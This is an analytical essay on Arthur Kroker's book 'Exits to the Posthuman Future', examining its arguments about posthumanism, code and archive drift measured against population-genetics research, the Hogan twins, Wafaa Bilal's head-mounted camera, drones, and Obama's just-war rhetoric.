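# Arthur Kroker's "Exits to the Posthuman Future" (2014): code, drift and intelligent machines

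## The book and its idea of exits from the human condition

*Exits to the Posthuman Future* (2014), a work of media theory by the Canadian political theorist Arthur Kroker, is about how digital networks, biotechnology and increasingly autonomous machines are changing the idea of a human being. Kroker thinks that the old lines between bodies, minds and data have already begun to break down, that the change follows no plan, and that nobody can yet tell where it leads.

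Kroker was born in Ontario in 1945 and earned his doctorate at McMaster University. He became professor of political science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, where he held a Canada Research Chair in technology, culture and theory. From 1993 until 2017, he and his wife, Marilouise Kroker, edited *CTheory*, one of the first scholarly journals to appear only online.

The book began as talks. Kroker used its title for one at Concordia University in October 2010, according to the University of Victoria's *Keynotes & Lectures*. The same list includes talks he gave in 2011 and 2012 on "Thinking the Future with Marshall McLuhan", "After the Drones" and "Trajectories of the Posthuman", and all three phrases appear in the book's table of contents. The Krokers also gave a talk under the book's title in New York on 9 March 2012. The gallery's announcement, Artists Space's *Exits to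 the Posthuman Future* (2012), lists technology, bodies and "neuro-diversity" among its themes, the last of which reappears in the title of the second chapter.

### What "posthuman" means here

*Exits to the Posthuman Future* applies the word "posthuman" to people now alive, rather than to a creature that will come after us. "We are already living at the accelerating tip of the posthuman future," Kroker writes in the introduction. In his account, four assumptions have ended: that humanity is a single species clearly separate from others, that each person has a private inner life, that knowledge is ranked from authorities downwards, and that human beings are the standard for valuing everything else. Biotechnology and a growing respect for other species unsettle the first assumption. Communication media carry the nervous system outside the body, which puts inner life on display. Social networks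 and phones scatter knowledge into connected fragments. Genetics casts doubt on human supremacy by allowing for beings that Kroker calls "part code/part skin".

Kroker writes that something "indispensably human" persists in protest, unrest and memory. So he uses "posthuman" to describe a condition in which people still recognise themselves as people but can no longer say with confidence where a person ends.

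That is very different from transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to lift human beings past their present physical and mental limits. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains the difference through the prefixes. "Trans-" means going beyond or overcoming the human. "Post-" is more ambiguous, and the critical posthumanists Herbrechter works with use it for a continuing critique of humanism and of its question about what being human means. Banerji and Paranjape (2016) draw a similar line in *Critical Posthumanism and Planetary Futures*, a collection with a chapter by the Krokers. They describe transhumanism as an optimistic story in which a superhuman machine absorbs or replaces us, and posthumanism as the criticism of that story, including its ties to big capital.

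Kroker belongs with the critics, though a little awkwardly. Herbrechter says that critical posthumanism does not concentrate on constructing posthuman futures, whereas Kroker puts the future in his title and sketches several versions of it. But he refuses to recommend any of them as an upgrade. He calls the posthuman neither solely utopian nor fatally dystopian, and he sets his account beside earlier ones by Katherine Hayles on how people came to think of information as something without a body, Cary Wolfe on ethics across species, and Francis Fukuyama on the dangers of biotechnology.

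### Technology turned back on itself

Kroker states his central claim in one sentence of the introduction, where he defines the technological posthuman as the moment when "the power of technology turns back on itself" and undermines ideas such as subjectivity, privacy and bounded consciousness. In his review, *Arthur Kroker, Exits to the Posthuman Future*, Aaron Landry also identifies this sentence as the book's main argument.

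In outline, Kroker argues that technology grows by putting new parts of life into code. Once it has coded the parts that were easy to reach, the remaining parts are those people had treated as private, marginal or beyond measurement. To absorb them, technology has to break down the ideas that kept them separate, above all the idea that each self has an inner life others cannot enter. People had relied on that same idea when they asked whom technology was supposed to serve, so the more technology succeeds, the less certain anyone can be about what it is for.

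Kroker's first illustration is a patent application for an iPhone app. The owner touches the side of the phone, which sends her heart rate and rhythm to a central monitoring station, and the station warns her to go to an emergency room if something looks wrong. The inventors add that the app could also verify identity, as a fingerprint does, because every heart has its own electrical signature. Kroker concludes that the owner now has two hearts, one organic and one virtual, and that the virtual one can pass freely from medicine to security.

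The example shows how a signal that once interested only a patient and her doctor can become a credential, even if the patient wanted only the medical use. It does not show that the idea of privacy has lost its influence, because someone who objects when a border guard reads her pulse is relying heavily on that idea. By Kroker's account, the app existed as a patent application, so he describes a possible use of data that no one had yet experienced.

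The introduction also discusses printing replacement organs. Landry reports that Kroker accepts the promised health benefits but warns that if people can print new organs without end, life itself may become the "fatal remainder", the leftover of the process, and we may become a species of the living dead. This is more a provocation than a forecast. It assumes that replacement would go on indefinitely, and it doesn't address the brain, which matters most here because a patient with a printed brain, unlike one with a printed kidney, might not be the same person.

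Both examples depend on a disagreement with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that technology held both a danger and a "saving power". Kroker agrees, but argues that every innovation now combines the two and that people find the danger as attractive as the rescue. If he is right, listing a device's benefits and drawbacks separately misses that the drawbacks are part of its appeal. The heart monitor is poor support for the claim that danger attracts people, because its customers want to survive a heart attack and nothing in the example suggests that the loss of privacy tempts them.

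A closer ancestor of the central claim is the tetrad of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist. The tetrad is a set of four questions that ask what a medium enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it retrieves from the past, and what it reverses into when pushed to its limit. The heart monitor, for example, might enhance a person's watch over her own body, make some clinic visits obsolete, retrieve the old habit of feeling one's own pulse, and reverse into a security check. Landry notes that Kroker adds a darker side, since whatever a medium enhances also brings into view what has been lost, silenced or pushed aside. The idea of technology turning back on itself reads very much like McLuhan's fourth question, applied to technology as a whole instead of to one medium at a time.

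### Acceleration, drift and crash

Kroker organises the book around three words, to which he gives very unequal space: accelerate, drift and crash. "Accelerate" has one chapter of about sixteen pages, on what he calls the posthuman imagination. "Drift", a term he borrows from genetics for change by accumulated chance, has five chapters, on code, history, the archive, the screen and media. "Crash" is the longest section and has two halves. The first covers military drones and Guardian Liberalism, Kroker's name for a politics that combines moral certainty with killing at a distance. The second has a chapter on power turned against itself and one on McLuhan. The book ends with a short epilogue on media theory.

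The relationship between acceleration, drift and crash is less clear than the book's layout suggests. Landry describes drift as eventually replacing acceleration. But in *Body Drift in the Writings of Judith Butler*, an interview with Maravelis about his previous book, Kroker spoke of "simultaneous impulses towards acceleration, drift, and crash". Simultaneity fits his material better, because phones kept getting faster after social media began to change the archive, and a drone strike needs speed as much as anything in the first part does.

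Kroker takes his idea of speed from Paul Virilio, the French theorist who treated the speed of vehicles, weapons and images as a political force in its own right. Landry calls Virilio and McLuhan the prophets of acceleration, and says the acceleration in the book reflects the deep tie between technology and speed. Kroker thinks that devices, by giving a mind access to far more information than it could gather alone, produce kinds of self that nobody could have imagined beforehand. His debt to Virilio predates *Exits*. Lovink (1992), reviewing an earlier book of Kroker's on French thinkers, already described him as reading French theory as a prophecy of the "speed life" of the coming century. The University of Victoria's list of his publications, *Books*, includes two essays, from 2008 and 2010, with Virilio's name in the title.

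Speed also helps to explain why the introduction dwells on uncertainty. Landry counts four kinds, and Kroker's text supports this. In digital life, a drive to put every part of social existence into code coexists with a popular taste for zombies, clones, avatars and aliens. In politics, governments impose austerity and tighten discipline while crowds in the street rethink what power and justice should mean. The economic uncertainty is between an old capitalism of outsourcing, broken unions and fossil fuels and a hoped-for green economy built on new forms of media, medicine and education. The ideological uncertainty is a crisis of legitimacy, as people stop believing that the alliance of governments and large corporations behind new technology acts in their interests. Kroker mentions the Occupy movement, the Arab Spring, street protests in Quebec and Idle No More, an Indigenous protest movement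 that began in Canada. Landry's summary also includes Black Lives Matter, which Kroker does not list.

This is a recognisable description of the mood around 2012, but it has a gap as an argument about technology. People who protest against cuts to public spending are opposing their government, and it takes a further premise to show that they are also opposing the technological society. Kroker partly concedes this when he grants that the protests often pursue specific political demands and says only that the wider crisis is "what we may be witnessing today".

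### Two of the exits

In *Exits to the Posthuman Future*, an exit is a way out of the human condition as people had known it. According to the publisher's description, the future will be very different depending on which exit we take "or, perhaps, which exit chooses us". The description gives two broad destinations: a gathering storm of abandonment, inertia, disappearance and substitution, or a new critical awareness, the posthuman imagination, that could take in the full complexity of life. Kroker opens the introduction with a crossing that is partly chosen and partly forced, the trolley ride between San Diego and the Mexican border. Migrant workers begin to queue for the trolley at four in the morning, out of what he calls "humiliated necessity".

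The second chapter discusses five exits, two of which Landry describes. These two differ in whether the exit was chosen, since one involves sisters who were born conjoined and the other an artist who asked for an operation.

The sisters are Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins from British Columbia whose skulls merge at the top. Kroker's source for them is a piece of journalism by Susan Dominus (2011), *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, which the *New York Times Magazine* ran in print under the headline "Inseparable". Landry mistakenly calls it a short story. Dominus spent five days with the family and went in as a sceptic, as she told Carpenter (2011), in *Susan Dominus Delves into the Lives and Minds of a Remarkable Pair*. The distinction matters because a reporter, unlike a fiction writer, has to give evidence that one girl sees through the other's eyes.

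The twins' neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, believes that a strand of tissue links the girls' thalamuses. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the rest of the brain. If he is right, a signal from Tatiana's eyes could split there and reach the visual areas of both brains, arriving in Krista's a fraction of a second later. When the girls were two, he tested the idea by covering Krista's eyes, attaching electrodes to her scalp and flashing a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the part of Krista's brain that assembles images. The test also worked with the roles reversed. The results never appeared in a journal. Dominus found that some neuroscientists doubted whether scalp electrodes could identify the region involved, though most would accept that any response pointed to some connection.

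Dominus made her own observations when the twins were four. Krista gulped juice, and Tatiana, who was not looking, put a hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa!" When their mother put a thermometer in Krista's mouth, Tatiana complained. Their neurologist handed Tatiana a toy turkey where Krista could not see it and asked Krista what her sister was holding. Krista answered, "Robin?" At other times the connection seemed to fail. David Carmel, a cognitive neuroscientist at New York University, offered Dominus the more ordinary explanation that one twin may feel the tiny movements her sister makes and guess the rest. Nobody had done a controlled study at that point.

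Nine years later, the situation had improved only a little. The philosopher Tom Cochrane, a different man from the surgeon, reviewed the later television documentaries in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020). He reports that each twin could describe things shown to the other while her own eyes were covered, and that each could move some of the other's limbs. After Tatiana hurt herself in a sledging accident, Krista said that she had felt it but that it had not hurt her. The twins also said that they talked to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by having them silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud together, but no scientist had reported trying it. The accounts also differ on small facts, such as whether Tatiana dislikes ketchup, as Dominus writes, or Krista does, as Cochrane writes.

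Better experiments would not resolve the deeper difficulty. If signals cross from one brain to the other, they could produce a single experience that both girls have, or two separate experiences that resemble each other. Cochrane argues that practical tests and the twins' own reports fit either account. He concludes that the twins probably do share some experiences, but his conclusion relies on a general principle that the content of consciousness has a definite location in the brain. A reader who rejects this principle can accept every observation and still deny that the twins share experiences.

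By Landry's account, Kroker finds in the twins the "enigmatic meaning of connectivity itself" and asks whether this is what it means to be human today. The twins are a striking picture of networked life but hard to accept as an instance of it, since the link between them is living tissue that formed before birth, without any device. The link has not merged the girls into one person, either. As they dressed one morning, Krista in gray and Tatiana in pink, each announced, "I am just me," and Dominus never heard either of them say "we". The case does challenge one of the assumptions Kroker thinks is failing, that a sensation can belong to only one person, but it gives no reason to think this assumption is failing for anyone else.

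The artist Wafaa Bilal deliberately connected himself to the internet. He was born in Iraq, fled in 1991, spent two years in refugee camps and later taught photography at New York University. For 3rdi (2010), a project he describes on his website, he had a camera mounted on the back of his head. A cable connected it to a laptop he carried, which sent one picture a minute to the site over a mobile connection. Bilal unveiled the pictures on 15 December 2010, as part of the exhibition that opened a new museum of Arab art in Doha, and meant to continue for a year. He regretted having so few images of the places he had been forced to leave, and wanted a record of what he was leaving behind. Because nobody chose the shots, he hoped the camera would produce what he called an "innocent" image.

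Landry says Kroker retells this story along with Bilal's remark that people are often physically in one place and psychologically in another. In the chapter, the story is an example of acceleration, in which devices multiply the selves a person can be.

About two months after the operation, Bilal was still in pain and sleeping badly, and he showed a reporter the three titanium bolts in his skull, according to Inter Press Service's *Iraqi Artist Becomes World's First Human Camera* (2011). On 4 February 2011, he had surgery to remove one of the posts because his body was rejecting it. Until the wound healed, he wore the camera on a strap around his neck to keep taking pictures, as he explained on 3rdi.

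The images could keep coming because the stream did not depend on the physical join between Bilal's body and the camera. The camera sent nothing to his brain, so to see what was behind him he had to turn round or look at the website like everybody else. The project is therefore weak evidence that a body and a data network had merged, and the only evidence of a new kind of self is Bilal's own account of what he intended. It is much better evidence about other people's privacy, since anyone who walked behind him could end up online without being asked, although UCSB's *Get camera implanted in head* reports that he had to put a lens cap on when he was on university property.

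## Code drift and archive drift: digital culture compared to genetic change

Kroker uses population genetics to explain how a whole culture changes, which individual cases such as the Hogan twins and Wafaa Bilal cannot do. Genetic drift is random change in how common different gene variants are, and he thinks digital culture changes in a similar way.

### Genetic drift in numbers

Suppose a gene has two variants, neither of which helps or harms its carriers. Each person carries two copies of the gene, so N people carry 2N copies. The next generation's copies are in effect a random sample of this generation's, and a sample rarely matches its source exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. The smaller the draw, the more its mix of colours is likely to differ from the urn's.

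If a variant makes up a fraction p of the copies now, its share one generation later has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/2N).

The square of this figure, the variance, appears in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, a commentary on the work in which the geneticist R. A. Fisher introduced the mathematics of chance changes in finite populations. When p is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.05 for 50 people and 0.005 for 5,000. So roughly two times in three, the variant's share will stay between 45 and 55 per cent in the small population and between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent in the large one.

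The changes add up because each generation samples from the last. Hedrick, in *Genetic Drift*, simulates four populations of 20 individuals, each starting with a variant at a frequency of one half. In one population the variant had replaced the alternative by generation 19. In another it had died out by generation 28, and the remaining two still had both variants after 30 generations. The outcome in any one population couldn't have been predicted, but a neutral variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its present share, so one that makes up a tenth of the copies has a one in ten chance.

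Mutation supplies new genetic variants and drift then eliminates most of them, which is why Hedrick describes drift as always reducing variation. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sampling counts as drift when the physical differences between variants don't affect which of them get reproduced, and as selection when they do.

### The essay "Code Drift"

Arthur and Marilouise Kroker first compared digital culture to genetic change in a talk, *Code Drift* (2009), and developed the comparison in an essay of the same title (2010). The book's third chapter is also called "Code Drift".

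The Krokers treat data as a genome. They write that data has "come alive" as a network of technological organs, with people as its willing attachments, and that the growth of information culture is evolution "literally, not metaphorically". They quote a genetics dictionary's definition of drift and apply it to technology. Nobody can program code drift in advance. It happens when people find unexpected uses for a technology, and these small departures accumulate until the technology has become something else. This makes the Krokers more hopeful than Virilio, who might see social networks only as detaching people from places. They also see people using these networks to text, resist and improvise.

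In genetic terms, though, an unexpected use is a mutation. Drift would occur if the new use then spread or died out for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. The Krokers conflate the two when they write that genetic drift produces "unpredictable streams of genetic variation". This makes their claim look easier to support than it is, because finding inventive uses of the internet is much easier than showing that the successful ones succeeded by luck.

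The Krokers next describe people as "tethered to mobility". Mobile phone owners keep stopping to look at their screens, although the phones were supposed to free them from the desk. In the Krokers' account, the body becomes more fixed as messages move faster. Their bleakest example is retirees in a casino who wear identity cards around their necks and plug them into the slot machines, which leaves their hands free to play. The observation is sharp, but it is an odd illustration of drift, since a casino has every reason to design machines that keep players attached.

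The Krokers derive the "data body" from such attachments: a person's flesh and the information about it, considered as one thing. They expect its enhanced form to become the dominant kind of self in augmented reality, where digital information overlays the physical world. They can't say whether that will be good. The same digital imagination serves both artists who want to speak about local things and an increasingly militarised system of control.

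The essay ends with what the Krokers call data trauma. The writer Alvin Toffler had described people overwhelmed by the pace of change as suffering from "future shock". The Krokers claim the reverse, that the human mind copes well while data "cannot keep up" with the speed of perception. They point to brains that reorganise themselves after injury, science fiction that outruns technology, and the pleasure people take in computer games. They add that data comes to resent being left behind and turns on human beings through surveillance.

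None of this shows that data is slow. The Krokers give no speed for either side of the comparison, and recovering from an injury doesn't mean a brain has kept pace with anything. Data also cannot resent anyone. But a more modest claim seems true. A file records what someone did at a particular time, and the person goes on changing, so a surveillance system that relies on the file may treat her as someone she no longer is.

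The essay's genetics also contains what looks like a slip, "neural" for "neutral". The Krokers quote a dictionary entry under the heading "Neural Mutation", although the definition itself concerns "neutral or nearly neutral mutations". In their second quotation from the dictionary, "neural mutations" spread by chance. The correct term comes from the geneticist Motoo Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution, according to which most of the molecular changes that biologists detect make no difference to survival and therefore drift. The theory depends on the competing variants being equally good, a condition that is lost when "neutral" becomes "neural". The Krokers build on the wrong word, writing of a "wetware map of neural mutation" and asking whether its laws already shape human subjectivity, as though geneticists had a theory about mutating nervous systems. If they intended a pun, they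 don't signal it.

### A whisper in Manhattan

The essay's main example is a loudspeaker technology that the Krokers call hypersonic sound. The speaker sends out a narrow beam at a pitch too high for people to hear, but the original recording becomes audible to people standing in the beam, and only to them. According to the Krokers, the A&E television network installed such a speaker near a billboard on a busy street in downtown Manhattan to advertise its series "Paranormal State". Pedestrians heard a voice whisper, "Who's there? What's that? It's not your imagination." As word spread, New Yorkers flocked to the spot to hear it.

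The Krokers apply McLuhan's tetrad, his four questions about any medium, to the beam. It makes the ordinary ear obsolete, since that ear is fixed to the side of the skull and open to every noise. It creates a customised ear that picks up only the sound aimed at it, even on a crowded subway. It retrieves the intimacy of touch, because a whisper for one person feels like "a data tickle". Pushed to its limit, it reverses into silence, as each person is enclosed in a private cocoon of sound that shuts out the shared noise of the street.

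The reversal is the most interesting of these answers, because a device for getting people's attention would end up leaving them nothing to hear in common. But ordinary headphones would yield much the same four answers. It's also hard to find any drift in the story. A network bought a device for a purpose, the crowd did what an advertiser would have wanted, and no one in the Krokers' telling used the beam in a way its owner had not planned.

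McLuhan's tetrad also fits poorly with the idea of drift. The Krokers call the tetrad a manifesto for "code drifters" and hold that code drift structures all new media. But McLuhan meant his four questions to capture laws that every medium obeys. If every medium reverses when pushed far enough, then media change has a pattern that people can state in advance, and code drift is supposed to have no such pattern.

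### Whether a culture can drift

A claim that digital culture drifts "literally, not metaphorically" needs to specify the population, the copies and the generations. The Krokers come closest when they say that people "sample" digital products much as sperm and eggs are sampled by chance, and that each stage of the internet leaves discarded media behind. This suggests a population of users, with each adoption of an app or a phrase counting as a copy. They do not say how long a generation lasts, and they do not count frequencies. A literal claim about drift also does not fit their statements elsewhere in the essay that software is "disloyal to evolutionary logic" and that the digital genome has a "telic destiny", meaning one directed at a goal.

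Drift can affect variants that are deliberately designed or popular. Design explains where a variant comes from, but a carefully designed product can still spread or vanish by luck. Under purely random copying, a common variant gets copied more often because there is more of it. Selection begins when people copy a variant because of its characteristics. Copying also stops being neutral when people favor common variants and copy them more often than their share would predict.

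The best support for the literal reading comes from research that the Krokers do not cite. In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) simulated a population in which N new individuals replaced the old ones each round. Each newcomer copied a randomly chosen predecessor or, with a small probability μ, invented a new variant. No variant was better than another. Over 1,000 rounds, most variants stayed rare and a few became very common, approximately following a power law, P(v) = C/v^α. Here P(v) is the proportion of variants that reach frequency v, C is a constant, and a higher α means that very common variants are rarer. α depended on Nμ, the average number of inventions per round.

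Bentley and colleagues then looked for the pattern in real records. For first names, they treated each birth as an individual and each name as a variant. A 1990 US census sample of 6.3 million people contained 4,275 female names and 1,219 male names, and both sets closely followed power laws. Because parents introduce more new names for girls, the model predicted that α would be 0.13 higher for girls than for boys. The difference was 0.14 in records of baby names by decade, but the census data matched less closely, with a difference of 0.20.

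The model also fitted 35 types of decoration on roughly 7,000-year-old pottery from farming settlements near Bonn. It did less well with US patents, where each citation of an earlier patent counted as a copy. Fewer patents than the model predicted had only a handful of citations. Drift excludes copying something because it is relevant, so the mismatch may arise because applicants must cite relevant earlier work.

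Later work weakened the two better cases. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that deterministic forces govern baby names almost entirely. A name rises and falls like an infection with a delay and a memory, even though the overall distribution of common and rare names resembles the result of pure drift. When Shennan himself returned to early Neolithic pottery, he and Kandler (2013) concluded that neutral copying did not adequately describe changes in the frequency of decorations. *Random drift and culture change* had already noted that some models with selection are very hard to tell apart from neutral ones. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) adds that if several ways of copying lead to similar predictions, even a result rejecting neutrality is hard to interpret.

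Still, random copying remains a serious hypothesis for some parts of culture. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* compares the keywords of different research fields. The most common keywords kept changing in the social science cases, as drift predicts, but settled down in the physical sciences. Drift can also occur without mindless copying. *Words as alleles* proves that a chain of Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs about a language from what they hear, follows the same mathematics as genetic drift.

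The speed of drift in digital culture depends less on how many people there are than on how many of them get copied. Chance changes shrink as populations grow, and Acerbi (2023) observes that online media give people an almost unlimited number of others to copy and make accurate copying quick and easy. But Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, show that if everyone copies from R randomly chosen role models, the culture drifts as fast as a population of R people. Suppose each of a million users holds one variant of a trait, and half of them hold the same one. If they copy from one another freely, the standard deviation of that variant's share after one round of copying is 0.0005. If they all copy from the same 100 accounts, it is 0.05, a hundred times larger.

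This is a better argument for code drift than any the Krokers give, but its weak point is that the model assigns role models at random, whereas people usually follow an account because they like what it posts. *A conceptual and empirical framework for the study of online cultural evolution* argues that competition for attention probably strengthens selection online. It also reports preliminary evidence that clickbait titles have become more common across platforms, which would be selection rather than drift if they spread because their wording makes people click.

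Nettle (2017) argues in *Hanging On To The Edges* that cultural cases differ greatly from one another and resemble the genetic situation to different degrees, so "information culture" is too broad for a single answer about how closely it resembles genetic change. Landry describes drift culture as only "metaphorically related" to genetic drift, which is the more defensible reading. But a metaphor can only express Kroker's idea that digital culture has no direction, not give a reason to believe it.

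### The archive that keeps everything and loses everything

Landry explains only one of the book's other kinds of drift, archive drift, and just mentions history, screen and media drift. Kroker had set out archive drift in a 2011 essay, and he reused at least some of its wording in the book. The essay already contains the remark that "digital culture is always liminal", or permanently on a threshold, which Landry quotes from page 81 of the book. It also contains a passage about how living among screens alters perception without anyone's consent, which may be a forerunner of the chapter on screen drift.

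Archives used to be bounded collections of things such as letters, newspapers and recordings. In the essay, Kroker argues that social media have changed both the contents and the form of archives. Their contents now extend to the whole of life, including identities on Facebook, performances on YouTube, places on Google Maps and genetic data on 23andMe. Their form is looser because nobody finishes or closes the collection, and users keep adding to it, linking its parts and remixing them. "Drift" here refers only to the absence of a boundary and a final purpose, and no longer to chance in what gets copied.

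Kroker imagines that this could lead to "FaceLife", a continuous record that people would make of their own lives from birth to death, including their relationships and locations. He attributes the underlying idea to Google's long-term strategy but cites no document for it. The record would leave nothing out, and people would be unable to leave their past behind. Landry finds a similar prediction in the book, that constant archiving will trap people in an echo chamber that is partly their own invention.

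Kroker contrasts this with the pleasures of the older archive, where a reader working alone may come across a forgotten letter and see something new in it. The example is well chosen because a letter can be rediscovered only if people were able to forget it.

Later in the same essay, Kroker argues almost the reverse. Digital collections suffer from link rot, in which links gradually stop working. Software also goes out of date, and a collection can decay while still looking complete. Kroker thinks no preservation technique can stop this. It is difficult to see how the same archive could both preserve everything and inevitably fall apart.

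Online content does decay. The Pew Research Center reported in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38 per cent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Twitter posts disappeared faster, with nearly one in five no longer publicly visible within months. But Pew took its sample of old pages from Common Crawl, which stores copies of web pages, so a page could disappear from its address while a copy survived elsewhere.

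That removes much of the contradiction. A dead link stops the public from reaching a page, but it doesn't make a company delete what it has stored about the person who wrote it. Someone could lose her own photographs when a website closes while an old accusation against her remains in a database she cannot see. Kroker misses this possibility because he treats decay as something that just happens to code and says little about the owners who decide what to keep. Pew's figures suggest that such decisions matter. More than 40 per cent of tweets in Turkish or Arabic had vanished within three months, about twice the overall rate. Most of the tweets that disappeared came from accounts that had been made private, suspended by Twitter or deleted. A geneticist who saw variants disappear at such unequal rates and for similar reasons would suspect selection.

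## Drones, robots and the politics of killing at a distance

Little about an armed drone is left to chance, since engineers design it for a purpose, a government buys it, and somebody decides whom it will kill. Kroker discusses it under "crash", the part of *Exits to the Posthuman Future* about technological power that turns against its makers. He gave a talk called "After the Drones" at a symposium in San Diego in April 2012, according to the University of Victoria, and led a *Drone Warfare Seminar* (2013) at his own research centre. The chapter that grew out of this interest is only eleven pages long, while the next one, on the politics of the people who send the drones, is about thirty.

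### Heidegger and the humanlike drone

"After the Drones" takes from Heidegger the idea that technology has always shaped human identity. Landry reports that Kroker accepts this but thinks Heidegger missed that people also shape technology. Kroker infers that technology may have a human destiny. He expects drones to become more like us, rather than evolve away from us, as they develop and refine "affect", roughly the capacity for feeling, while people become more like drones. He calls the result the "age of perverse drones".

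This is an odd correction to Heidegger. In "The Question Concerning Technology", which the Krokers cite in a later essay on drones, Heidegger starts from the ordinary view that people make technology and use it for their own ends. He calls that view correct but finds it shallow, because it leaves out how modern technology changes the way things appear to us, so that a river looks like a supply of power and a forest like a supply of wood. Someone who already sees the world this way will build machines to match, so pointing out that people build the machines does not answer Heidegger.

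In any case, the fact that people shape drones does not show that drones are humanlike. People have shaped church bells for centuries, with great care for the emotions they stir, and no bell has felt grief. Kroker needs a further premise, that makers pass on their own capacities to the things they make, and a reason to think that feeling is one of the capacities passed on. Makers do pass on their purposes, as when a drone follows a car because somebody wanted it followed.

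Engineers could program a machine to recognise fear in the way a person runs, or train it on records of human behaviour until it imitates anger convincingly, without the machine feeling anything. It is also hard to see why an air force would want a drone with real emotions, since it might refuse to kill out of dread or keep killing out of enjoyment. Kroker's word "perverse" suggests that he is thinking of something like a drone that enjoys killing.

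He may mean less than this. Writers on media often use "affect" for a power to move people, whether or not the thing that moves them has an inner life. In that sense, a drone circling over a village already has a great deal of affect, because the people below are afraid of it. Drones could plausibly get better at frightening or soothing people, but that would not make them humanlike, since even a siren can frighten people.

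The prediction that people will become more like drones holds up better, and it never depended on the correction to Heidegger. If technology shapes human identity, working with drones should change the people who do it. Ganguly (2024) quotes a description of this change among people in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. They learn to "resist calls on their humanity" and "are called to conform to the drone". She also quotes a US military official on the "constant stare" that drones make possible. Maintaining this stare might be part of what makes people conform. No person can watch a house for twenty-four hours, so a crew has to work in shifts, and each member sees a fragment of someone's day and checks it against a list of suspicious signs.

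That is a theorist's description, though, and nobody has measured what it describes. An operator who has to resist these calls can still hear them, so even on this description she does not yet resemble a drone.

Landry objects that Kroker fails to ground this future adequately, and not for the first time in the book. Kroker's best reply is in a later piece written with Marilouise Kroker. "Dreaming with Drones" (2016) offers "a number of scenarios" about the "dystopian subjectivity invested in drones". If people invest drones with subjectivity, they are imagining the drone's inner life, as a child does with a doll. The rest of the piece discusses contemporary art meant to awaken "affective conscience" about drones, and there too the feelings belong to people. A scenario about what we project onto a machine needs some evidence about us, but none about the machine. However, this reply gives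 up the claim that Landry objected to, because a drone that only seems to feel has not developed any affect of its own.

### Guardian Liberalism

Chapter nine is about the politicians who use such machines. Landry describes Guardian Liberalism as a fusion of "distant technology and cold violence", driven by an absolute sense of good and evil. It rests on faith in a broad sense, the belief that the guardian is struggling to bring more good into the world. It is also technocratic, since the guardian state relies on technology for its security and military goals.

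Kroker finds this outlook in several of Barack Obama's speeches. The important one for the idea of a just war is his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, given in Oslo in December 2009. Obama listed the traditional moral conditions for a just war: a country must fight as a last resort or in self-defence, use proportionate force, and spare civilians whenever it can. He honoured Gandhi and Martin Luther King but declined to be guided by their examples alone, because he thought non-violence could not always stop evil. Kroker calls this Obama's tragic sense of politics.

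Brookings' *The Best Speech of Obama's Presidency* presents the contrast with Gandhi and King a little differently, saying that Obama distinguished his responsibilities from theirs because they had led as private citizens. On this account the difference lies in the job, since a president may owe a country protection that a campaigner does not, even if the two agree completely about good and evil. Someone could therefore draw Obama's contrast without being an absolutist, so it is weaker evidence for Guardian Liberalism than it looks.

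Some of the lecture's admirers provide stronger evidence. The New Republic (2009) quotes the neoconservative writer Robert Kagan, who was pleased that Obama did not shy away from "Manichaean distinctions", which divide the world into good and evil. Michael Gerson, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, thought the passage "very American". The magazine's own contributor disliked the lines despite accepting the idea of a just war and having supported the wars that Obama cited, which shows that people who aren't pacifists can share Kroker's unease about the language.

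But the same lines describe the need for force as a recognition of "the imperfections of man and the limits of reason", which is not how absolutists usually talk. The Jerusalem Post's *Obama's tragic sense of war and peace* (2010) explains that the lecture was tragic because Obama admitted that even a just or necessary action can have unavoidably bad consequences, which leaders must keep in mind while they pursue it. Someone sure of being on the side of pure good has less reason to dwell on the harm that side does.

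Kroker attributes both attitudes to Obama. They are in tension, but one person could hold both. A leader can be certain who the enemy is and sorry about the bystanders, and perhaps being sorry makes it easier to carry on, because it reassures him that he is decent. That would be a disturbing kind of liberalism and would deserve a name. But to show that Obama practised it, one would have to examine his decisions about particular strikes, because his speeches can only show how he wanted people to understand those decisions.

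The conditions for a just war do not mention distance, and they apply to a soldier with a rifle as much as to a pilot at a console thousands of miles away. Distance might make them harder to meet, since a government that risks none of its own pilots may use force well before it is the last resort. It might also make them easier to meet, because the pilot of a drone that can circle all day can wait for children to leave a house, while a pilot who is low on fuel and under fire cannot. Whether killing at a distance corrupts the just war therefore depends partly on how governments use the extra time.

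### An earlier, kinder portrait of Obama

Kroker had already discussed the Nobel lecture in an essay, *The Arab Spring* (2011), where he calls Obama's outlook "charismatic liberalism", a mixture of salvation, security and freedom. By salvation he means the habit of seeing American wars as part of a struggle between good and evil, and here he thinks Obama differs little from Bush or Ronald Reagan. He thinks Obama differs from them on freedom, because the non-violent struggle of African Americans for their rights touched Obama deeply and changed how he saw the world.

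Kroker complains that the prison at Guantánamo is still open, that Obama supports harsh surveillance at home, and that American bases and alliances with oppressive governments contradict Obama's words. Kroker still admires Obama's June 2009 speech at Cairo University, in which Obama named colonialism as a source of Muslim mistrust and defended both a Palestinian state and America's bond with Israel. He calls Obama's appeal to what Jews, Christians and Muslims share a "courageous attempt" to change the religious basis of politics. He also thinks that the United States under Obama had begun to admit the limits of its power and to prefer "seduction", or winning people over, to force. He leaves open whether charismatic liberalism is the last ideology of a declining empire or appeals to something that all people have in common.

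Very little of this warmth appears in Landry's account of the book. He still describes security and salvation, as military technology and moral certainty, but not freedom. He covers the chapter in a single paragraph, so he may have left out some sympathy.

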